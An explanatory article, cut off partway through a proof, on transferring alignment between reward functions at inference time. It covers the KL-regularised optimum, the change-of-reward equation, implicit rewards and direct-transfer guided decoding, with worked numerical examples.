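# Transferring alignment between reward functions: using a model aligned to one reward to generate for another

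## Aligned models, reward functions and the transfer problem

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that its responses score well on a reward function, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. When a developer publishes the resulting model, it is tuned to that one reward function. Transfer between reward functions means using such a model to generate text that scores well on a different reward function. The user adjusts the generation process without changing the model's weights.

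### Generating text one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. A language model therefore defines a distribution over whole responses as well as over next tokens. The theory of alignment mostly uses whole responses, while the methods for steering a model during generation work on tokens.

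Developers usually build chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers, then fits a reward model to human preferences, and finally trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model before that last stage is the reference model, π_ref.

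### Reward models

A reward model is typically a language model with a changed output layer, so that it returns a single score r(x, y) in place of token probabilities. Its training data are pairs. For each prompt, a person or an automatic judge compares two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual way of turning scores into a prediction about such a pair, the Bradley–Terry model:

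P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If two responses score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over the pairs. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

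The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 therefore give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, and adding a constant to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the fit. The scale is also arbitrary, in that each reward model ends up with its own. For this reason, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) decline to compare score margins across reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The arbitrary scale also complicates some forms of transfer, which require subtracting one reward model's score from another's.

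The score also applies to the response as a whole. People compare finished answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the training methods work at the level of the response rather than the single token. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), the central paper on transfer, formalizes this by giving every token a reward of zero except the one that ends the response, which earns the full r(x, y). A reply that opens with "It depends" may turn out excellent or useless, and the preference data doesn't indicate which at that point. Steering generation token by token therefore requires working out each token's value from rewards that arrive only at the end.

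### What alignment training aims at

The last stage of RLHF does not simply maximise the reward. It looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Chittepu and colleagues give two reasons for having it: it preserves the quality of the language, and it guards against over-optimising a reward that only approximates what people want.

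KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the reference model gives two possible responses 50% each and the new model gives them 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.5), or about 0.33.

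The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Chittepu and colleagues prove a version with an added safety cost, which reduces to this formula when the cost has no weight.

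The 88% above comes from this formula, with rewards of 1 and 0 for the two responses and β set to 0.5. The formula multiplies the better response's weight by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88% after normalization. The expected reward is then 0.88, the penalty is half the KL divergence of 0.33, and the objective is 0.72. A model that always gave the better response would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, so it would score 0.65, while the unchanged reference model would score 0.5. With β at 0.25, the optimal probability of the better response rises to 98%. A response that the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by the reward factor.

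Nobody can compute this distribution directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so training approximates it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights in limited steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the optimal distribution to fit the language model directly to preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Neither method is guaranteed to reach the optimum, but the theory of transfer usually assumes that a published aligned model has reached it.

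### Steering a model whose weights stay fixed

Retraining is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, group of users or change in safety requirements. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and use more computation for each response.

A hospital that wants discharge instructions in plain language might have a reward model fitted to patients' judgements of which of two explanations was easier to follow. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If N = 4 and the scores are 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.7, the patient receives the second response. A softer variant picks one of the N responses at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi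 et al., 2026) approximates the resulting distribution as the original distribution multiplied by exp(r/τ), which is the alignment optimum with a temperature τ in place of β.

Best-of-N can only choose among the responses the model generates. If one response in a hundred is really plain, a set of four will include one about 4% of the time, and a set of a hundred will include none roughly a third of the time.

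Guided decoding intervenes earlier. It changes the next-token probabilities during generation according to a score for the wanted reward. Some methods obtain that score by handing the unfinished text to the reward model, which is cheap but asks for a judgement on a kind of input that the preference data did not contain. The more principled score is the token value, written Q: the reward one can expect for the finished response if a given token comes next and a stated model writes the rest. One estimates it with rollouts, continuations sampled all the way to the end so that the reward model has something complete to score. The adjusted probability of a token z, after the text s so far, is then

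π(z|s) exp(Q(s, z)/α) / C(s)

with C(s) again a normalising constant. The decoding strength α plays a part like that of β, at the level of tokens, and a small α pushes harder toward high value.

Suppose the hospital's text so far reads "You should" and the model gives "administer" a probability of 0.6 and "take" a probability of 0.4. Three rollouts after "take" score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so the estimated value of "take" is 0.8. Three rollouts after "administer" average 0.2. With α = 0.5, the probability of "take" rises from 0.4 to 0.69. The program draws a token from the new distribution and repeats the process at the next position.

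A token's value depends on which model generates the rest of the response. If that model slides back into clinical vocabulary after half a sentence, "take" will look hardly better than "administer", even though a better model could have continued well from "take". Ideally, the value would be computed with a model that is already good at the target reward, but a hospital that had such a model would already have most of what it wanted. Controlled decoding, an earlier method by Mudgal and colleagues, uses the reference model instead, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this substitution loses a good deal of reward.

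### The transfer problem

The hospital can get a published chat model that its developer aligned to general helpfulness, but it cannot retrain the model, perhaps because it lacks the hardware. In other cases the obstacle is access. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the owners of many leading models expose only some outputs, such as token scores, which makes fine-tuning impossible. The transfer problem is how to use the helpful model, unchanged, to generate text that scores well on plain language. The terms below apply throughout.

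| Term | Symbol | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | π_ref | the chat model before alignment to helpfulness |
| Baseline model | π_BL | the published chat model |
| Baseline reward | r_BL | general helpfulness |
| Target reward | r | plain language, as patients judge it |
| Target model | π_r | what aligning the reference model to plain language would produce; nobody has trained it |

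Aligning one model to everybody's rewards at once, to avoid the problem, can leave each user with a lower reward than a model of their own would give. Takakura and colleagues show this with a small example in which a response is a number y between 0 and 1, and two users have the rewards 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². The first user wants 0 and the second wants 1. A model trained on the average of the two rewards, with no KL penalty, always answers 0.5, so each user receives 0.75 instead of the 1 they would get from their own model.

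The models needed for transfer are now easy to obtain. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, whose weights anyone can download from Hugging Face, the main public host. Its regional series shows cumulative downloads rising from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026 (its methods section gives over 3 billion for the whole tracked list). Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads, and users can run models of that size on modest hardware. Automated pipelines and repeated downloads inflate these figures, which also include unaligned base models, but the correction would have to be very large to suggest that aligned models are scarce. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models of all kinds on Hugging Face.

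Reward models are fewer but not rare. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than a hundred, including some they trained themselves. In July 2026 Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded 77,305 downloads over thirty days for the most popular dedicated reward model in their pool, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and 42,101 for the runner-up, ArmoRM. ArmoRM is particularly relevant here because it predicts 19 separate objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, before combining them into one score.

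Reward models are less varied than one would expect from their number. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. A high rank on that benchmark also doesn't mean that a reward model captures what a particular user cares about. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the benchmark score correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). A user with a specific concern may well need a specific reward, and is then unlikely to find a published language model already aligned to it.

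Chakraborty and colleagues named the two forms of transfer in May 2024 and presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They had noticed that the spread of openly available aligned models gave guided decoding the better text generators it had lacked.

Direct transfer is guided decoding that treats the baseline model as already aligned to the target reward. It samples rollouts from that model, scores them with the target reward and uses the scores as token values without further correction.

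Indirect transfer is used when the baseline model's reward differs from the target reward. It draws rollouts from the baseline model in the same way, but weights each one to account for the difference between the two rewards, so that the average approximates what the target model's rollouts would have given.

The hospital needs indirect transfer, unless the rewards for helpfulness and plain language are so similar that ignoring the difference does little harm. Indirect transfer requires more information, because the hospital needs the baseline reward as well as its own. The developer of a chat model may have kept that reward private or, with DPO, never trained a separate reward model.

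## The equation that turns a model for one reward into a model for another

Anyone who knows both rewards can write the hospital's target model's distribution over responses in terms of the baseline model's, even though nobody has trained the target model. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and uses only the exact solution of the alignment objective. Chakraborty and colleagues base indirect transfer on the resulting equation.

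### Dividing one optimum by the other

Suppose that training the baseline model reached the optimum for the baseline reward. The exact solution then gives

π_BL(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_BL(x, y)/β) / Z_BL(x)

The target model has the same form, with the same reference model and the same β:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x)

Dividing the target's formula by the baseline's removes π_ref, which appears in both:

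π_r(y|x) / π_BL(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / exp(r_BL(x, y)/β) · Z_BL(x)/Z_r(x)

A quotient of exponentials is the exponential of the difference. Multiplying both sides by π_BL therefore gives the change-of-reward equation:

π_r(y|x) = π_BL(y|x) exp[(r(x, y) − r_BL(x, y))/β] · Z_BL(x)/Z_r(x)

The difference r − r_BL is the reward gap, and the exponential is the response's importance weight. Responses with a higher target reward than baseline reward get larger weights than the others.

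Neither Z term depends on y, so their ratio multiplies every response to a prompt by the same number. To see which number, add up the baseline probabilities times the weights over all responses:

Σ π_BL exp[(r − r_BL)/β] = (1/Z_BL) Σ π_ref exp(r_BL/β) exp[(r − r_BL)/β] = (1/Z_BL) Σ π_ref exp(r/β) = Z_r/Z_BL

The sum is the average weight of a response drawn from the baseline model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A program can approximate a draw from the target model without computing the sum exactly. It draws a batch of responses from the baseline model, computes their weights, and picks one response with probability proportional to its weight.

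The normalisation also cancels the arbitrary offset of reward models. Adding 10 to the baseline reward of every response multiplies all the weights by exp(−10/β), and the division removes that factor. The scale still matters, so if the developer rescaled the baseline reward before training, the user has to rescale it in the same way.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is a vague reply that scores zero on both rewards, B is a thorough explanation in moderately plain language, and C is a very plain sentence that scores zero on the helpfulness reward. The numbers below use β = 0.5.

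| Response | π_ref | r_BL | r | π_BL | Weight | π_BL × weight | π_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.171 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.368 | 0.280 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7.389 | 0.507 | 0.529 |

The baseline column is the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r_BL/0.5) and then normalized. The factor is 1 for A and C and 7.389 for B, so the products for A, B and C are 0.5, 2.217 and 0.2. Dividing them by their sum, Z_BL = 2.917, gives 0.171, 0.760 and 0.069.

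The same calculation gives the target model directly. The factors exp(r/0.5) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, the products are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, and their sum Z_r is 2.793. Dividing each product by Z_r gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

The change-of-reward equation gives the same numbers when applied to the baseline model. The reward gaps are 0, −0.5 and 1, so the weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(2) = 7.389. The weighted probabilities add up to 0.958, which is 2.793/2.917, as the derivation requires. Dividing each weighted probability by 0.958 gives the last column.

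The average target reward is 0.35 for the reference model, 0.45 for the baseline model and 0.68 for the target model. Most of the increase from 0.45 to 0.68 comes from C, which the baseline model produces only 7% of the time. A small batch may contain no C, so estimates that rely on the weights can vary widely.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that even the exact optimum can give the worse of two responses a higher probability, if the reference model made that response sufficiently more likely. With β = 2, the target model in this example would give A 41%, B 32% and C 27%, the reverse of their order by target reward. A user who applies the equation perfectly gets that distribution and has to choose a smaller β to change it.

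### Unequal penalty strengths

The developer and the user need not want the same β. If the developer trained the baseline model with strength β_BL and the user wants a target model with strength β, the same division gives

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_BL(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β − r_BL(x, y)/β_BL]

where ∝ means equal up to the normalising constant. Each reward now has its own divisor, so the weight no longer depends on the reward gap alone. Even when the two rewards are identical, the weight differs from one response to another, because the user is asking for a stronger or weaker version of the same alignment.

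If the developer had trained the example's baseline model with β_BL = 0.25, its probabilities would be 0.029, 0.959 and 0.012. The correct weights would then be 1, exp(1 − 4) = 0.050 and 7.389, which give the same target model as before. A user who wrongly assumed that the developer had used 0.5 would keep the old weights and get 6%, 75% and 18%, with B at more than twice its correct probability. To apply this form, a user therefore needs to know the developer's β as well as the baseline reward.

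If the baseline model started from a different model π′ and the user wants the target model to stay close to π_ref, the weight must also include the factor π_ref(y|x)/π′(y|x).

### Cancelling the baseline model

A user who lacks the baseline reward can replace it with model probabilities. Rearranging the formula for the baseline optimum gives

r_BL(x, y) = β log[π_BL(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z_BL(x)

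The log-ratio term is the implicit reward, and the other term is constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the weight turns it into

exp[(r − r_BL)/β] = exp(r/β) · π_ref/π_BL · 1/Z_BL

In the change-of-reward equation, the Z_BL here cancels the one already there, which leaves

π_r(y|x) = π_BL(y|x) · [exp(r(x, y)/β) · π_ref(y|x)/π_BL(y|x)] / Z_r(x)

The term in brackets is the new weight. For A, B and C it equals 2.917, 1.073 and 21.55. These are the old weights multiplied by Z_BL, so normalising them gives the same target model.

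Now π_BL appears once as a factor and once as a divisor, so it cancels and leaves the definition of the target model. The program uses the baseline model only to sample responses. The baseline model determines which responses the program gets and how often, and dividing by π_BL corrects for how often. The baseline model's training no longer affects the result. The β in the formula is the one the user wants for the target model, and the developer's β no longer appears.

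Suppose the developer had stopped training early, leaving the baseline model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The implicit-reward weights become 1.667, 1.631 and 7.389, and still give 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Weights computed from the explicit baseline reward would stay at 1, 0.368 and 7.389, since neither reward has changed, and would give 0.153, 0.094 and 0.753. These weights correct for the full preference for B, but the model has learned only part of it, so B gets 9% instead of the correct 29%.

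Berdoz and colleagues note that the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO equals the reward behind the human preferences only if training reaches the optimum, which it rarely does. The implicit-reward form does not require the two rewards to be equal, because it divides by the baseline model's actual probabilities.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use a sampler with no baseline reward. They want responses from a large model, π_ref, reweighted by a reward, but they sample from a small model, which takes the place of π_BL. The method draws several candidates from the small model, weights each by the exponentiated reward times the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. On mathematics and science benchmarks, it was more accurate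 than sampling from the small model and weighting by the reward alone. In some settings it also beat the same procedure run on the large model, and it cut total response time by up to 28%.

The method still requires coverage, because weights can only rebalance responses that the sampler produces. If the baseline model never produced C, the weighted distribution would settle at 38% for A and 62% for B however many samples the program drew. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, state formally that every response with a positive probability under the reweighted model must also have one under the sampler. They relax this condition by drawing from several small models, which only have to cover the target together. Their experiments use three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one tuned for mathematics, one for general instructions and one for code,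 to propose reasoning steps for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. If the selected step has too low a weighted reward, the program discards it and samples from the large model instead.

Language models give every token some probability, so coverage nearly always holds in theory. Common sampling settings break it by discarding unlikely tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues consider only the ten most likely tokens at each position, so their method cannot generate any response that needs a less likely one.

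Coverage alone doesn't make the baseline model a good sampler either. In the example, the reference model produces C 20% of the time and the baseline model only 7%. The reference model is therefore better for finding C, even though the baseline model has the higher average target reward.

### What each form requires

| Requirement | With an explicit baseline reward | With the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
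| Samples from the baseline model | yes | yes |
| Target reward for each sample | yes | yes |
| Baseline reward for each sample, on the scale used in training | yes | no |
| The developer's β | yes | no |
| Probability of each sample under the baseline and reference models | no | yes |
| Baseline training that reached its optimum from the shared reference model | yes | no |
| A baseline model that can produce every response the target model can | follows from the optimum | yes |

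The explicit form suits a model whose interface returns only text, provided its developer has published the reward model and the training settings. The implicit form suits open models, since anyone who has the weights can compute the probability of a text. It also requires the reference model, so the developer must have released the version from before alignment. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, use Starling-7B together with OpenChat 3.5-7B, the model from which it was trained. The decoding method of Berdoz and colleagues needs only a pair of this kind.

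If the reference model is unavailable, the user can substitute another model, and the result is the substitute aligned to the target reward. The hospital could use the published chat model as both baseline and reference, which makes the ratio 1 and the weight exp(r/β). If the chat model is the optimum for helpfulness at the same β, the result is the optimum for the sum of the helpfulness and plain-language rewards, which may be closer to what a hospital wants than plain language alone.

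The implicit form has a numerical weakness. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the two models' token probabilities compound. If the reference model gives each token 1.02 times the probability that the baseline model does, the ratio for a 300-token response is about 380. Berdoz and colleagues warn of a related problem when the log-ratio is used to score single tokens. Where the reference probability is tiny, a very small absolute change in probability during training can produce a huge ratio. They therefore restrict the choice to tokens that are plausible under the aligned model.

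### From whole responses to single tokens

To generate from the target model one token at a time, a program needs its next-token probabilities. The probability that the target model continues the text s with the token z is the total probability of all responses that begin with s and z, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. By the change-of-reward equation, each of these responses contributes its baseline probability times its weight. Grouping them by their next token gives the exact token-level form:

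π_r(z|s) = π_BL(z|s) · E[w | s, z] / C(s)

Here w is the weight of a finished response, E[w | s, z] is the average of w over rollouts from the baseline model after z, and C(s) is the normalising constant. The equation multiplies the baseline model's probability for each token by the average weight of the finished responses that follow from it, then rescales the results.

Suppose that A starts with one token and that B and C both start with another, "Take". The baseline model gives "Take" a probability of 0.829. After "Take", 91.7% of its rollouts are B, with a weight of 0.368, and 8.3% are C, with a weight of 7.389, so the average weight is 0.949. Multiplying probability by average weight gives 0.786 for "Take" and 0.171 for the first token of A. After normalisation, "Take" has a probability of 0.821, which equals the sum of the target probabilities of B and C. Repeating the calculation after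 "Take" gives 36% for B and 64% for C, and multiplying these by 0.821 gives their target probabilities, 0.292 and 0.529.

The equation exponentiates the reward gaps before averaging them. The average gap after "Take" is −0.376. Exponentiating this average would give a weight of 0.472 instead of 0.949, and "Take" would have a probability of 70% instead of 82%. Averaging first understates the value of an opening that usually leads to something mediocre but occasionally to something excellent.

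The exact form differs in the same way from ordinary guided decoding, which exponentiates an average reward. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the exact quantity a "soft" value, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). As β grows, it approaches the plain average of the rewards, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest reward any continuation can reach. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind RLHF and DPO.

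Indirect transfer also differs from the exact form because it exponentiates a weighted average of target rewards, with a separate decoding strength α. Even with perfect estimates, the resulting tokens generally do not follow the target model's distribution.

The exact form also works with the implicit reward. The probabilities of the text already written are the same for every candidate token, so they cancel. The program only has to compute the ratio of reference to baseline probabilities for the candidate token and the rollout after it.

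### Origins in optimal control

The equation is older than aligned language models and comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which studies agents that are rewarded for their actions but penalised for departing from a given way of acting, called the prior policy. In language model alignment, the reference model is the prior policy, and its actions are tokens.

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considered systems that drift at random from state to state when left alone. A controller may replace the drift probabilities p(s′|s) with any others, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the two. The system also incurs a running cost in each state and a final cost where it stops. Todorov defined the desirability of a state as D(s) = exp(−v(s)), where v(s) is the lowest expected cost from that state onward, and showed that the optimal controller is

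u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) D(s′) / Σ p(s″|s) D(s″)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the drift is the reference model, the final cost is −r/β and there is no running cost. The desirability of an unfinished text is then the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's rollouts. Todorov's controller is the exact token-level form with the reference model as the sampler.

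The desirabilities satisfy a linear equation, so solutions to old problems can be added to solve new ones. Todorov considered problems that differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. If a new problem's exp(−f) is a weighted sum of the old exp(−f₁), exp(−f₂) and so on, its desirability in every state is the same weighted sum of the old desirabilities. The best controller is then a mixture of the old controllers. In each state, an old controller's share is its weight times its problem's desirability there, divided by the sum of these products. In a preliminary model of a two-jointed arm, with about 20 million discrete states, Todorov mixed the controllers for two targets. The combined controller moves the hand to one target or the other, depending on where it starts, and can switch targets if something knocks the hand off course. The rule works only for final costs that can be built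 from the old ones in this way, and the same limit applies when a user wants a mixture of several rewards.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) requires only one solved task and allows the new reward to differ from the old one in any state. For instance, an agent that has learned to reach one place in a maze may now have to reach another. The paper defines an auxiliary task whose reward is the new reward minus the old one and whose prior policy is the old optimal policy. It proves that the optimal policy for the auxiliary task is also optimal for the new task, and that the new task's value for each action is the old value plus the auxiliary value.

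The change-of-reward equation is the same result for whole responses. It has the form of the alignment optimum, with π_BL in place of π_ref and the reward gap in place of the reward. The target model is therefore what one would get by aligning the baseline model to the reward gap, that is, by maximising

E[r(x, y) − r_BL(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_BL)

In the same paper, Adamczyk and colleagues prove a result that corresponds to the implicit-reward form: changing the prior policy leaves the optimum unchanged if the reward is adjusted by a suitable log-ratio of the old prior to the new one. In the terms used here, aligning π_ref to r gives the same model as aligning π_BL to r + β log(π_ref/π_BL). They also cite a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that one can construct a reward that makes a given policy optimal, provided the policy gives every action some probability. An imperfectly trained baseline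 model is therefore the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, which is why the substitution works even when the model is not optimal for the reward its developer intended.

Adamczyk and colleagues require the two tasks to share their dynamics, penalty strength and prior policy. Shared dynamics can be hard to achieve for a robot, but text generation always has them, because choosing a token just appends it to the text. The other two conditions correspond to the shared β and reference model in the explicit form. They also suggest an alternative to sampling new rollouts at every position, which is to learn the auxiliary values offline from data recorded on the old task, replacing the recorded rewards with the reward gap. For a language model, this would mean scoring stored responses from the baseline model and training a separate network to predict the correction.

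## Direct transfer: using the aligned model's continuations to value each token

Guided decoding is only as good as its estimates of token values, and a token's value depends on which model completes the response. Direct transfer uses a published model already aligned to the target reward to complete it. Two earlier methods, ARGS and controlled decoding, did not use such a model.

### Scoring the text so far

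Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did without a continuation. Their program appends each candidate token to the text so far and passes the unfinished text to the reward model. Chittepu and colleagues give the general form of such rules, in which the score of a token z after the text s is

log π_ref(z|s) + w · r(x, s followed by z)

The constant w corresponds to 1/α. The rule is fast because it calls the reward model only once for each candidate. However, it relies on scores for unfinished text, which the preference data didn't cover, and a token that raises the score immediately can still lead to a poor completion.

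Chakraborty and colleagues give an example where the prompt asks for JavaScript code that converts the number 31 to binary. The ARGS output contains no code, only a list of further exercises, such as converting an octal number to decimal. Every exercise is close to the topic, so the reward model may well have given each step an acceptable score. Their paper proposes a competing method, so the example is weak evidence of how often ARGS fails this way.

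### Averaging over the reference model's continuations

Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, defines a token's value as the average reward of finished responses in which the reference model writes everything after that token. To avoid sampling continuations during generation, they train a small additional network that predicts this average from the unfinished text.

The average is well defined, but it isn't the exact value under a KL penalty. Suppose the text can continue with one of two tokens, each with 50% probability under the reference model. After the first token, every continuation scores 0.5. After the second, half the continuations score 1 and half score 0. Both averages are 0.5, so controlled decoding leaves each token at 50%.

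The exact value is the soft value introduced earlier, β log E[exp(r/β)], taken here over the reference model's continuations. With β = 0.1, the soft value of the first token is 0.50 and that of the second is

0.1 × log(½ e⁰ + ½ e¹⁰) ≈ 0.93

The target model therefore picks the second token 98.7% of the time. The second token is risky only if the reference model writes the rest. If a later token decides between the good and the bad ending, the target model will pick the good one almost every time. Controlled decoding with α = 0.1 would also pick the good ending after the second token, but it picks the second token only half the time. Its average reward is 0.75, against 0.99 for the target model.

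The soft value is an average over the reference model's continuations, so it doesn't require an aligned model. Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Q♯*, which learns the exact value from reference rollouts.

The soft value is hard to estimate from samples when good continuations are rare. Suppose one continuation in a thousand scores 1 after some token and the others score 0. With β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.31, nearly all of it due to that one continuation. Twenty rollouts from the reference model will miss it 98% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. A model aligned to the same reward with β = 0.1 produces the good continuation in 96% of its rollouts.

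The table compares four possible values for each token, with β = 0.1 throughout.

| Continuations under the reference model | Average, reference model | Soft value | Average, aligned baseline | Best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All score 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half score 1, half score 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One in 1,000 scores 1, the rest score 0 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

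The last column is what Chakraborty and colleagues call the optimal value, Q*. They define it as the highest expected reward that any model could achieve after the token, with no penalty on the later tokens. A model that is free to choose every token can always write the best continuation, so Q* is that continuation's reward. They object to controlled decoding because it uses the reference model's average in place of Q*.

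Direct transfer uses the aligned baseline's average. This is much closer to Q* than the reference average is, but it is higher than the soft value because it leaves out the KL penalty. The soft value equals the aligned model's expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. For the even gamble, the penalty for choosing one of two equally likely endings is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, which lowers the value from 1.00 to 0.93. The penalty is larger for the long shot.

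### The procedure

For each new token, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It takes the k most likely next tokens under the baseline model.
2. After each of them, it lets the baseline model write a continuation to the end of the response.
3. It scores each finished response with the target reward. The score is the estimated value of the token that led to it.
4. It multiplies each token's baseline probability by exp(value/α) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
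5. It draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, discards the continuations and starts again.

This is the general rule of guided decoding, with the baseline model supplying both the starting probabilities and the continuations. Controlled decoding has the same structure but uses the reference model for both.

Suppose another hospital has published a model aligned to the same plain-language reward. The text so far reads "Take one tablet", and the program considers three candidates with α = 0.25.

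| Candidate | Baseline probability | Score of the rollout | Probability × exp(score/0.25) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "twice" | 0.55 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 0.51 |
| "every" | 0.35 | 0.9 | 12.8 | 0.48 |
| "orally" | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The rollout after "orally" went back to clinical vocabulary, so the reweighting nearly eliminates that token. The two good candidates become almost equally likely. With α = 0.1, "every" would lead by 63% to 37%. With α = 1, the probabilities would be 55%, 39% and 6%, close to where they started. Chakraborty and colleagues use α = 1 and k = 10 in their experiments. How strongly α = 1 reweights the tokens depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. With k = 10, the method generates ten continuations for every token of the answer, which makes it slow.

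Versions of the paper differ slightly in how they choose the next token. The May 2024 preprint draws it at random, as in the fifth step above, while the NeurIPS version takes the candidate with the highest value/α + log π_BL(z|s). In the example, the NeurIPS rule would always choose "twice" at α = 0.25 and "every" at α = 0.1. Taking the maximum removes the variety that the KL penalty is partly meant to preserve and makes the outcome more sensitive to errors in the scores.

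Such errors are likely because both versions score only one rollout per candidate. Suppose two tokens have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the scores of individual rollouts are normally distributed around those values with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one rollout each, the two tokens are ranked in the wrong order 41% of the time. With sixteen rollouts each, this falls to 17%. An aligned baseline model also helps here if its continuations are more consistent than the reference model's.

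### What the theorem guarantees

Chakraborty and colleagues prove two bounds for direct transfer. They assume that the baseline model is the exact optimum for the target reward with penalty strength β.

The first bound concerns the gap between the reward of the best possible response and the expected reward of guided decoding:

gap(x) ≤ β KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref) − α h(x)

Here ρ* is a model that always gives the best response to the prompt x. The quantity h(x) measures how far guided decoding moves from the baseline model. It is the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the response and averaged over guided responses. Since h(x) is never negative, the second term can only reduce the bound.

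The second bound limits the distance from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and responses have at most T tokens, then

KL(guided decoding ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1/β + T/α) r_max

The proof of the first bound splits the gap in two. One part is the difference in reward between the best response and the baseline model. The baseline model maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it does at least as well as ρ* on that objective:

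E_ρ*[r] − β KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_BL[r] − β KL(π_BL ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_BL[r]

The baseline model therefore falls short of the best reward by at most β KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref).

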